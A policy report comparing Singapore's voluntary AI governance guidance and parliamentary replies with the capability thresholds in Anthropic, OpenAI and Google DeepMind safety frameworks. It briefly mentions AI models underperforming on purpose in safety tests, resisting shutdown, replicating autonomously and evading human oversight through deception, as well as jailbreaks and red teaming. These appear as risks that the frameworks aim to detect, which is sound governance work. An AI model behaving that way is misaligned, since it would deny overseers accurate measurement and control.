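# Singapore's AI testing guidance and the safety frameworks of AI developers

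## Developer safety frameworks and Singapore's AI governance bodies

A developer safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities an AI company tests its models for and what the company will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released its first in September 2023, and most leading developers have since published their own.

Singapore has published guidance on AI since 2019. Its government relies on voluntary practices for organisations that build or use AI, free testing software, accredited outside testers, and a list of research priorities developed with scientists from other countries. Like the safety frameworks of AI developers, this approach relies heavily on testing. A developer with a safety framework has said in advance what it will do after a bad result, while a company that tests its product with Singapore's tools decides for itself how to respond.

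### The six parts of an if-then commitment

The core of a developer safety framework is the if-then commitment, a promise to respond in a specified way if a model reaches a specified threshold. For example, a developer might promise that if its model can walk a novice through making a known pathogen, it will not release the model until it can reliably block such requests. Such a commitment needs a named capability, a threshold, a test of whether the model has reached it, a safeguard that is then required, a rule for what happens if the safeguard is not ready, and someone to check.

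The examples here come from three current frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI was still classifying models under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in September, although Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company had started on a replacement.

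OpenAI names three capabilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It lists a capability only if it can measure it and sees a plausible way for it to cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it must be something nobody could have caused with the tools of 2021. An earlier version of the list included political persuasion, which OpenAI removed because it did not meet these criteria. A model's ability to deliberately underperform in safety tests is on a separate list for further research.

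A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a developer's framework requires added safeguards or limits. Anthropic sets one at AI that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each capability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for instance, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

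These are descriptions in words, so someone has to judge whether a model fits them. The thresholds for automated AI research are more quantitative. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if, for instance, it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. A model can cross Anthropic's threshold if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Even so, Anthropic reworded its threshold in July and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

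The tests are evaluations, structured trials of what a model can do or tends to do. Before release, OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model its framework covers. Each evaluation has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. An internal committee can then ask for a "deep dive", which may include laboratory studies or red teaming, in which experts act as adversaries and try to make the system fail. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests on safety grounds and has the best available tools, because a determined attacker would find a way around the refusals. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Google DeepMind promises to look for dangerous capability levels throughout a model's life and calls its core tests early-warning evaluations (Google DeepMind, 2025).

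Anthropic's biological and chemical threshold provides the most concrete example of the safeguards required once a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic has committed to maintaining or improving a set of protections it calls ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level"). These include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous exchanges, and access controls for trusted users who need an exemption from the classifiers. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's restrictions, and has security controls against theft of the model. It reserves the right to change the details as long as the protection stays at least as strong.

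OpenAI will not deploy a model that has reached High until the safeguards are ready. If a model reaches Critical, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it also decides when the halt ends. The rule became relevant this summer, when OpenAI paused work on its Astra model after finding that it might have reached Critical in cybersecurity, as Constantin reported. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the classification, the company's first at that level, and set out stronger safeguards for the model's release.

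Anthropic's commitment to pause is weaker than it once was. Under the original policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current version commits Anthropic to delay in only two situations. Both involve models that have crossed the automated-research threshold or, in one of the situations, are about to cross it. One is that Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors. The other is that all the competitors with such models can make a strong case that their models are safe, and Anthropic cannot yet match them. In other situations, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

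Checking is the least settled of the six parts. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators "when available and feasible". It went further in November 2026, when it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company.

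Anthropic must obtain an outside review of its risk report when the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their findings. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment. Google DeepMind involves outsiders "where required or appropriate". A commentary on the latest version of its framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the company for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

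### From a proposal to state law

The idea for these frameworks came from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals, it proposed that developers adopt "responsible scaling policies". Anthropic published its policy that September, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

On 21 May 2024, a few days after Google DeepMind's publication, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that the British and South Korean governments hosted in Seoul. The signatories included the three companies above, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, with thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company could reduce them. Each also promised not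 to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

The Seoul text is about risk thresholds, levels of risk beyond which action is required. Risk is hard to measure directly because it depends on who obtains a model and what defences they meet, so developers mostly use capability thresholds as a measurable proxy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frameworks, none of which is a Singaporean company.

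Singapore's government was also in Seoul, where it joined 26 other countries and the European Union in a ministerial statement on 22 May 2024. They said they wanted to identify the thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, would be severe without safeguards. Eight days later, Singapore launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, the main document this report compares with developers' frameworks.

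The frameworks began as voluntary documents, and Anthropic (2026) still describes its policy that way, but American states have started to require them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the trade publication The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A similar Illinois law also starts in 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

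California's legislators let companies set their own capability thresholds but required them to publish and follow those thresholds. One consequence is additional paperwork. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices line up with California's law and the European Union's code of practice, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. Anthropic also deals with legal requirements in separate documents.

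### Models and applications

Developer safety frameworks cover models, while much of Singapore's guidance covers applications, and treating the two as the same causes a good deal of confusion.

A model is the trained AI itself, and an application is a product built on it. Suppose a bank in Singapore offers its customers a chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model. OpenAI is the developer of the model, the chatbot is the application, and the bank is the deployer, the organisation that offers the application to users. The bank has added its own instructions, connected the model to its records and perhaps installed a filter on the answers.

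The bank can test whether the chatbot quotes the wrong fee, reveals one customer's balance to another, or gives worse answers in Malay or Tamil than in English. These failures depend on what the bank has built, so OpenAI could hardly test for them in advance, and good results in its tests of the model are little evidence that the chatbot will avoid them. But the bank is in a poor position to find out whether the underlying model could help a novice make a pathogen. It normally reaches the model through an interface with OpenAI's refusals switched on, while OpenAI's own tests for that ability use a version that almost never refuses. Good results in the bank's tests are therefore little evidence about the model's most dangerous abilities.

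A government can tell deployers to test their applications without asking for anything like a capability threshold. It may still have good reasons to start with applications, since far more organisations in Singapore deploy AI than develop frontier models.

### Singapore's governance bodies

Five public bodies matter for this comparison, and none of them licenses AI models.

The Ministry of Digital Development and Information, called the Ministry of Communications and Information until July 2024, sets policy and answers for it in Parliament. Its minister, Josephine Teo, is usually the one who explains why Singapore has or has not passed a law on AI.

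The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), an agency under the ministry, both promotes and regulates the digital sector. It has binding powers over telecommunications and broadcasting, and it includes Singapore's data protection regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission. In AI, it has mostly worked through guidance. It wrote the 2024 framework with the AI Verify Foundation. IMDA's dual role matters when reading its documents, because it would have to enforce any unwelcome rule on the AI companies it is also responsible for attracting.

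The AI Verify Foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, set up in June 2023 to develop open-source tools for voluntary AI testing. Google, IBM and Microsoft were among its first premier members. Google and Microsoft also publish their own safety frameworks.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute studies how to test and evaluate AI and represents Singapore in an international network of similar bodies. In May 2024 the government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which was already working on technologies for trust in digital systems, the country's AI safety institute. The institute can ask a developer for access to a model, but it has no legal power to require access or delay a release.

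The Cyber Security Agency, which protects Singapore's computer systems, has legal authority under the Cybersecurity Act, chiefly over the owners of critical systems such as those for power, water and banking. A hospital or power company may therefore have binding security duties that cover the AI it uses, but these duties do not require the model's developer to test for dangerous capabilities. The agency's guidelines on securing AI systems are voluntary.

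### The main documents since 2019

Most of the documents in this list come from the bodies above, but the two editions of the Singapore Consensus record what an international group of researchers thinks the field should work on.

- January 2019: IMDA and the Personal Data Protection Commission publish the first Model AI Governance Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations that use AI. A second edition follows in January 2020.
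- May 2022: the same two bodies launch AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit, as a pilot. It becomes open source in June 2023, when the AI Verify Foundation opens.
- December 2023: the government publishes its second National AI Strategy.
- 30 May 2024: IMDA and the foundation launch the Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, after a public consultation that began in January.
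- October 2024: the Cyber Security Agency publishes its guidelines on securing AI systems.
- May 2025: the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities appears. In the same month IMDA consults on a starter kit for testing applications built on language models.
- January 2026: IMDA launches a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which covers systems that plan and act through tools with little human direction.
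- 2026: the second edition of the Singapore Consensus appears.

Singapore's documents appeared over the same period as the developers' own. The 2024 framework came out eight months after Anthropic's first policy and little more than a week after the Seoul commitments, so the if-then model was already available when it was drafted. Singapore may have adopted that model, postponed it or replaced it. If Singapore adopted it, at least one of these documents should name a level of AI capability that triggers a duty. If Singapore postponed it, the documents should treat such thresholds as desirable but leave them until the science or international agreement is further along. If Singapore replaced it, that would mean the government expects application testing and existing laws to serve the purpose that thresholds serve for developers.

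## What the 2024 framework asks for and what it says about risk thresholds

The AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*, published in May 2024, is Singapore's main guidance on generative AI and has no legal force. It covers models that produce text, images or other media, including the large language models that developers' safety frameworks cover.

IMDA and the foundation group their recommendations into nine dimensions: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance (ways of showing where content came from), safety and alignment research, and AI for the public good.

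The framework's recommendations apply to companies that make models and companies that deploy them. On accountability, it suggests dividing responsibility according to how much control each party has, as cloud-computing providers already do with their customers. In the example of the bank's chatbot, OpenAI would be responsible for the model and the bank for what it built on top of it. The framework says the details "will need to be worked out gradually". This would have been a natural place to ask model developers for capability thresholds, but the framework does not do so.

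### Safety practices and "food labels"

The dimension called trusted development and deployment covers how companies should build their systems, what they should disclose and how they should test.

The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA describe development techniques that much of the industry already uses. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. They also include filters on an application's inputs and outputs, and retrieval, in which the application looks things up in a trusted source before it answers. The two organisations say companies should assess the risks of their own use and choose accordingly, because companies are "best placed to determine what to use". A developer that makes an if-then commitment gives up some of that freedom, because it has promised a certain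 level of protection once its model reaches the threshold.

On disclosure, the drafters propose something like the label on a packet of food. They suggest seven items:

- the types of training data and how the developer processed them
- the computing infrastructure used for training and, where possible, its environmental impact
- the evaluations the developer ran and their main results
- the safety measures in place, such as corrections for bias
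- the model's known risks and what the developer is doing about them
- the intended use
- how the developer will use and protect users' data

Labels like these would help a bank choose between two models. But the framework does not list the tests that a developer must run before filling one in. A developer that had checked only for offensive language could fill in the evaluations line, and its label would look as complete as that of a developer that had checked whether its model could help someone make a pathogen. Developers can also adjust the level of detail to protect proprietary information. The framework leaves the industry to agree on a minimum, with or without help from governments and third parties.

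A label also mainly protects the people who read it. That works when the buyer bears the risk, as a bank does if its chatbot quotes the wrong fees. It works much less well for the dangers that developers' frameworks address, such as biological attacks, because the victims would not have chosen the model that helped the attacker.

The 2024 framework describes two main testing methods, benchmarks and red teaming, and says that both "fall far short" of a robust assessment. Most evaluations focus more on how well a model performs for its users than on its underlying safety. Many also have to be adapted to each model, which makes results hard to compare. The framework proposes a more standardised approach, which could include a baseline set of required safety tests developed in consultation with policymakers. It does not say what a developer would have to do after a bad result.

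### Outside testers, incident reports and research

The framework's section on testing and assurance covers testing by outsiders. The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA expect outside testers to begin with the same benchmarks and evaluations that developers use, so the tests themselves would not be independent at first. Later, testers should move to common methods, which international standards bodies could turn into formal standards. The suggested starting scope is fairness and robustness, meaning how well a system copes with unexpected or hostile inputs. Reproducibility and data governance could follow. Dangerous capabilities are not on the list, although the framework mentions in passing that several AI companies had promised the White House to have outsiders red-team their models. The framework also calls for a larger pool of qualified testers and, eventually, a way to accredit them. It presents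 credibility with users as the main benefit for a company.

The framework's advice on incident reporting borrows from cybersecurity. Software companies often pay independent researchers to find flaws, and the researchers typically give them 90 days to fix a flaw before making it public. The framework suggests that AI developers open similar channels for reporting safety flaws. It also says companies should have a process for telling the people affected by an incident and, in serious cases, the public and the government. As one reference point, it describes the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. It does not propose a deadline for Singapore.

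The 2024 framework discusses catastrophic risk under its research dimension. It acknowledges that existing safety techniques do not cover every risk and that people's ability to control AI has to keep pace with it. It describes research on training models to follow human intentions more closely, and on examining finished models by testing them and studying their internal workings. AI companies do most of this research, so the framework welcomes the new safety institutes in Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore, and calls for them to share scarce staff and resources.

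### The threshold passages

Seven passages in the AI Verify Foundation's text come near a threshold or a test for dangerous capabilities.

| Passage | Who is to act | On what | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space to define "model risk thresholds" | Policymakers, with no country or agency named | Models with potentially high risks | "Additional oversight measures", with no description |
| Extra disclosure for "customised or advanced models" | Developers | Their own models | They "can consider" disclosing more |
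| Lack of tests for dangerous capabilities | Nobody named | Models | A general call for better evaluations |
| Baseline set of required safety tests | Nobody named, in consultation with policymakers | Models | Running the tests, whatever the result |
| Stringent accuracy thresholds | Industry and the policymakers for each sector | High-risk uses such as medical diagnosis | Possibly mandatory, with no figure or penalty |
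| Materiality threshold for incidents | Nobody named | Incidents that have already happened | A formal report |
| Early detection of autonomous replication and long-horizon planning | Researchers | Trained models | None |

The passage on model risk thresholds comes closest to what developers do. It appears in the discussion of food labels, after a sentence about models that may pose high risks, such as advanced models with implications for national security or society. The framework says that governments will need more transparency about these models and that "there is space for policymakers" to set risk thresholds and oversee models above them more closely.

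The sentence's placement suggests that the measure is most likely fuller disclosure to the government. Disclosure is quite different from safeguards such as Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, which limit what a user can get out of the model and make it harder to steal. Oversight changes what officials know or may inspect, and they could know everything about a model that had no protections.

The drafters' choice of "risk" rather than "capability" also matters. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), published the following month, distinguishes the two kinds of threshold but says policymakers can use a risk threshold to help decide where to set a capability threshold. For instance, Singapore could first decide what chance of a mass-casualty attack is tolerable, then estimate how capable a model would have to be to push the chance above that level. But the sentence in the framework does not require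 policymakers to consider dangerous capabilities, so they could instead base a threshold on how many people use a model or how much computing power went into training it.

The passage mentions two of the six parts of an if-then commitment, the threshold and the response, but does not specify either. It lacks the other four: a named capability, a test, a rule for when a safeguard is not ready, and someone to check.

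I read this wording as postponing thresholds rather than adopting them. Replacement is harder to rule out, but the framework treats thresholds as something governments may legitimately set and never argues that testing applications would make them unnecessary. It also criticises the lack of tests for dangerous capabilities. The law firm Linklaters, in *Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI 2024*, saw the call for more transparency on higher-risk models as a possible sign of future changes in the law. However, "there is space for" commits nobody to act, and a government that meant to return to thresholds could have named an agency or a date.

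The accuracy thresholds for medical diagnosis work in the opposite direction from capability thresholds. A diagnostic tool has to reach an accuracy threshold before a hospital relies on it, while a developer takes on extra duties once its model becomes too good at something, such as finding flaws in other people's software. A model could pass every medical accuracy test and still be dangerous in the hands of a hacker. The passage on diagnosis is nevertheless where the 2024 framework comes closest to a binding rule, since it refers to "mandating" the thresholds, and it concerns a use of AI in a particular sector.

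The materiality threshold for incidents is the only one with a clear response, a formal report, and it takes effect after something has gone wrong. Reports may be a good way to learn about a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because the failures are frequent and mostly limited. But developers test before release whether a model could help someone kill thousands of people, because the first report would come too late.

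The 2024 framework calls for research into ways to detect autonomous replication (a model copying itself and running without permission) and long-horizon planning early. Detection is presumably meant to lead to action, but the framework includes no instruction to report a finding or hold back the model.

### What changed after the January draft

IMDA and the foundation had published a draft on 16 January 2024. AGORA, an online archive of AI policies, holds a plain-text copy, *Proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024). The government's position on thresholds did not change during the four months of consultation. The final version repeats word for word the draft's sentence on model risk thresholds, its complaint about missing tests for dangerous capabilities, its example of medical diagnosis, its call to define severe incidents, and its passage on detecting autonomous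 replication and long-horizon planning.

The final text differs only slightly from the draft around these passages. According to AGORA's copy of the draft, the drafters wanted human control to keep pace with "potential risks, including catastrophic risks". In the final text, they separated present risks, such as bias and made-up answers, from future catastrophic ones. This makes the catastrophic risks sound further away, though it may only have been meant to clarify. They also suggested that developers of advanced models consider disclosing more, and added that resources for safety institutes could include access to models. Both additions slightly favour closer scrutiny of the most capable models, but neither is a requirement.

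The Computer & Communications Industry Association, an international trade association for technology firms, commented on the draft in March. CCIA (2024) praised the drafters for generally avoiding rigid constraints. It argued that 15 days was too short for a meaningful investigation of an incident. It also asked them to remove the references to the European Union's AI Act and its proposed rules on AI liability, but the final framework kept those references.

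CCIA commented on five of the nine dimensions, but not on trusted development and deployment, which contains the sentence on risk thresholds. CCIA is only one association and may have had other reasons for leaving it out. But it objected at length to passing mentions of foreign laws, so it probably did not expect the thresholds to burden its members soon.

Two of CCIA's other requests are more surprising. It wanted any mandatory red teaming limited to frontier models, which it defined, following the companies' promises to the White House, as models more powerful than any already released. Here an industry group was proposing a trigger based on overall capability, to spare everyone else the cost. CCIA also asked IMDA to work with other agencies on a specific list of harms to test for, noting that most technology firms lack experts in biology and chemistry, while governments probably have them.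 An if-then commitment starts by naming the dangerous capabilities, and companies were asking the government to do that. The final text has no such list.

Unfamiliarity with what developers were doing does not explain the gap either. In the acknowledgements, the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA thank OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft for their feedback. They also thank Apollo Research, the US Department of Commerce, Singapore's Digital Trust Centre and individuals including Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Oliver Guest and Jamie Bernardi, who research the governance of frontier AI. Anthropic is not on the list, though a footnote mentions one of its training methods. OpenAI had published its first safety framework the month before the draft appeared, but the document cites no developer's safety framework. The acknowledgements do not show what anyone advised, so somebody may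 well have suggested capability thresholds and failed to persuade the drafters.

### The 2023 catalogue of tests

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation had already studied tests for dangerous capabilities in some detail. The foundation's *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations*, a discussion draft from October 2023, surveys the tests then available for large language models (LLMs) and sorts them into five categories: general abilities; performance in fields such as law and medicine; safety and trustworthiness; undesirable uses; and "extreme risks".

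The category of extreme risks comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues. It has two halves: dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and alignment risks, such as a model that resists being shut down. The compilers found tests for five of the dangerous capabilities:

- For cyberattacks and for acquiring weapons, they cite OpenAI's own report on GPT-4.
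- For autonomous replication, they cite manual red teaming by ARC Evals, now METR.
- For a model's awareness of itself and its situation, and for persuasion, they found benchmarks, along with a study of how an opinionated writing assistant sways its users.

They found no tests for five others: dual-use science (such as instructions for harmful experiments), deception, political strategy, long-horizon planning and building new AI systems. They also found none for any of the alignment risks, though they acknowledged that they might have missed some work.

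This partly explains the 2024 wording. The drafters wanted researchers to detect long-horizon planning early, but they had looked for a test of it and found none, and a threshold that nobody can measure is not much use. That reasoning does not apply to cyberattacks, weapons or autonomous replication, for which they had found at least some testing. Admittedly, in 2023 a company's report on its own model and a single group's manual red teaming were not standard tests that a government could apply to everyone. That is a good reason not to write a binding rule, but a weaker reason not to ask developers to publish their own thresholds.

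The AI Verify Foundation holds that only frontier models need the tests for extreme risks. It uses the definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which covers large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. The set of models that qualify therefore changes as the field advances. The first model that could help a novice make a pathogen would count as a frontier model when it was new, but an equally dangerous rival that only matched it a year later would not, while a capability threshold would cover both.

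For all other models, the compilers recommend a baseline of five attributes to test before release, whatever the model is for:

- robustness
- factuality, or whether the model's answers are true
- bias
- toxicity, meaning hateful, abusive, violent or profane language
- data governance, which here means whether the model repeats private or copyrighted material from its training data

They derived this list from the 11 governance principles behind AI Verify, Singapore's existing testing toolkit, which could not yet test generative AI. Seven of the principles concerned developing and testing models. Of these, the compilers dropped the ones that did not involve testing the model itself, such as human oversight, and the ones that did not suit language models in general, such as explainability. They drew the five attributes from the three that remained, which were robustness, fairness and data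 governance. Because the toolkit's principles dealt with how reliably and fairly a system does its job, this method was unlikely to produce a test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

The recommended tests are mostly public benchmarks, such as TruthfulQA for factuality, which Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used on their models. The compilers describe the tests as a necessary step towards a "minimum safety threshold", but they set no pass mark, so "threshold" here means little more than having run the tests. They also warn that they are not endorsing the tests' reliability or validity by recommending them.

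The strongest advice on dangerous capabilities comes near the end, where the AI Verify Foundation writes that organisations should "always ascertain" whether a model they are developing may pose frontier risks. If it may, they should use the latest tools to detect and assess those risks, in addition to the baseline. Meeting this condition leads only to more testing, so a developer that tested its model, found that it could help with a cyberattack and released it anyway would still have followed the advice.

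Even this advice became less prominent in 2024. The framework presents the catalogue in a box as a starting point for standardised safety evaluations, and lists the five baseline attributes there without the additional tests for frontier models. It does say that more detailed guidelines will follow on all nine dimensions. Later documents include the framework for AI agents, which the government launched in January 2026 and updated in May and June, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

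### What Singapore signed in Seoul

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) names Singapore among the signatories in its opening paragraph. The hosts' announcement, the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, also names Singapore as a signatory.

The ministers went further on thresholds than IMDA and the foundation did eight days later. Besides agreeing to help identify thresholds for severe risks, they named capabilities that could create such risks. One is giving meaningful help to non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, who want chemical or biological weapons. Another is evading human oversight by getting around safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by autonomous replication. The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds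 and define the dangerous capabilities, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

The AI Seoul Summit text does not specify what anyone must do when a model reaches a threshold. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recounts that the companies, in their own Seoul commitments, promised not to develop or deploy a model if its risks stay above the thresholds. The two texts were meant to work together. The UK government announced that the companies would take input from governments and AI safety institutes when setting their thresholds, and it counted Singapore among the countries with such an institute. Singapore thus accepted a share in deciding where to set the thresholds.

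The sentence in Singapore's framework was already in the January draft, so it did not come from the Seoul summit, which took place eight days before the framework was released. But the two texts are consistent. Singapore left room in its framework for policymakers to define thresholds, and it agreed at Seoul to help work out what they should be. This is the best evidence from 2024 that Singapore was putting off thresholds until there was international agreement, although neither text makes the connection explicit.

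The international work has not produced that agreement. In January 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that no authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds had appeared since Seoul. Part of the difficulty is vague wording. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, points out that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift", when applied to help with biological weapons, identifies the right danger but lacks the numbers needed to enforce it consistently. The ministers' phrase, a capability to "meaningfully assist", has the same weakness. Policymakers in Singapore who wanted to fill the gap left in 2024 would therefore have no agreed international standard to copy, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made their own thresholds public.

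## The government's case for regulating uses of AI and keeping guidance voluntary

The 2024 framework left open the possibility that policymakers would set thresholds for high-risk models but did not assign the task to anyone. Members of Singapore's Parliament have since asked several times when guidance on AI will become binding, and the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) has given much the same answer each time. It says the need for regulation depends on how people deploy AI, what harm may result and whether existing measures already address that harm. It also says standards for testing AI are still developing.

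One reason to regulate uses first is that the risk depends on the use. The same language model can write birthday poems and screen job applicants, but only the screening can unfairly deny someone a job. A fair hiring law protects applicants whether the employer relies on a language model or on a hunch. A rule about the model would also apply to the poems, and it would not protect applicants from employers who rely on hunches.

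### Replies in Parliament, October 2025 to July 2026

In October 2025, Andre Low asked what specific plan the government had to regulate the "high-risk capabilities" of AI agents, and whether it would include new legal powers. MDDI (2025) replied that many of the risks were "extensions of existing challenges", so existing laws and guidelines applied. The ministry was reviewing how to strengthen them for more autonomous systems, and government agencies were running trials to learn how to use agents responsibly. The ministry's answer covered risks and existing rules rather than capabilities, and the ministry did not say whether it wanted new powers over agents.

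In February 2026, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot Grok, Cai Yinzhou asked whether IMDA would require content filters and watermarks for high-risk AI tools, and how the ministry would audit AI models available in Singapore for compliance with the Model AI Governance Framework. MDDI (2026) answered that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing, and promised to update its policies "as standards and technical safeguards mature". Of all these replies, this one best supports the view that Singapore is postponing stricter rules. The ministry did not answer the question about audits. An audit would have had little force because companies are not required to follow the framework.

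On 6 May, Sylvia Lim asked what would trigger a change from voluntary guidance on AI agents to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) replied that the uses of agents and the appropriate safeguards were still evolving. The ministry said it would watch how different sectors deployed agents, learn from practice abroad and adjust the framework as necessary. It named no trigger, sector or date, and did not commit to making the framework enforceable.

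The next day, the ministry answered a question from Cai about harm that occurs even after a company has taken reasonable precautions. Such cases are difficult under existing law because a victim who sues for negligence usually has to show that someone was careless. Cai had asked whether the government was considering strict liability, under which a company can owe compensation without being at fault. MDDI (2026) acknowledged that such risks may persist and said that courts could apply contract and tort law (tort covers civil wrongs such as negligence). It neither accepted nor rejected strict liability, but said it would keep studying whether there were gaps in accountability.

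Alex Yeo asked the most direct question in the July exchange. Yeo quoted the government's promise in its updated AI strategy to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective", and asked which risk factors or thresholds would justify regulating a high-risk deployment. The reply (MDDI, 2026) is the fullest statement of the government's position. In it, MDDI lists the three factors as deployment, harm and existing measures, and says the government will act in time if existing measures are inadequate "and a suitable response can be designed".

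Yeo had asked for factors or thresholds, and the ministry gave only factors. It did not say how much harm would be too much, which deployments would need regulation, or who would decide that existing measures had failed. It did not list a model's capabilities as a factor, although they could count indirectly because a more capable model can do more harm. Yeo had also asked whether the ministry would require human oversight of fully automated decisions, such as hiring. The ministry pointed to employers' duties under the Workplace Fairness Act but did not say whether a person would have to review such decisions.

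The July reply has since become MDDI's standard answer. When Cai asked in August whether requirements for high-consequence deployments would become mandatory, MDDI (2026) referred to the July reply. In September, Cassandra Lee asked about compulsory disclosures for sensitive uses, such as in healthcare or with children. MDDI (2026) repeated the three factors and described IMDA's transparency guidelines for chatbots as a "voluntary baseline".

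The ministry has not explained why it names no triggers, but there are reasonable arguments for leaving them out. A fixed trigger can tie the law to a poor measurement, and companies may design their products to stay just below it. The drawback is that neither companies nor the public can tell how close Singapore is to regulating, and Parliament has no agreed test for judging whether the government has waited too long.

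### The laws the government relies on

The case for voluntary guidance depends heavily on the laws around it. Ministers mention these most often:

| Law | What it covers | Who mainly has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Data Protection Act | Collection, use and protection of personal data | Organisations that hold the data |
| Workplace Fairness Act (still "upcoming" in July 2026) | Unfair employment decisions, with or without AI | Employers |
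| Online Criminal Harms Act | Scams and other online crimes | Online services and users who receive official orders |
| Broadcasting Act and online safety codes | Harmful online content | Social media and other online services |
| Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act | Digitally generated or manipulated content about candidates during elections | Anyone who publishes it |
| Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act | Online harassment and similar harms | Platforms and people who post the material |
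| Tort and contract law | Compensation for harm or broken agreements | Whoever a court finds liable |

Lawmakers wrote some of these laws recently, with AI in mind. The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, for example, sets up a commission to deal with harms including AI-enabled harassment and the publication of people's private details, according to the legal publisher Conventus Law.

A developer such as OpenAI could fall under several of these laws, for instance because it holds personal data. But none of them requires a developer to check, before release, whether its model can help someone build a weapon. Tort law might make the developer pay damages, but only after harm has occurred.

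The ministry also relies on guidelines for particular sectors. In the July reply it mentioned the Ministry of Health's guidelines on AI in healthcare and a consultation on AI risk management by the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator. It said such guidelines might not be "for compliance at the outset" but would give regulators useful feedback for future policies. This is probably the best argument for voluntary guidance, because a regulator can see which advice banks find impossible to follow before turning any of it into law. But the argument holds only if regulators eventually turn the advice that works into rules, and the ministry has not said when they would.

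Teo also gave a commercial reason in *Opening keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*, a speech on testing AI agents. She argued that a company that can give high assurance on safety will stand out from its competitors and attract more interest. That incentive may well work when a bank chooses software to handle its customers' money, but like the 2024 framework's food labels, it does little for people who never chose the product.

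### The framework for AI agents

The Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which Teo launched at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, sets out the ministry's approach in the most detail. IMDA wrote it for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, according to Marketing-Interactive's *IMDA sets guardrails for agentic AI with new framework*. The framework is voluntary, and IMDA invited comments and case studies to refine it, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's framework for agentic AI systems*.

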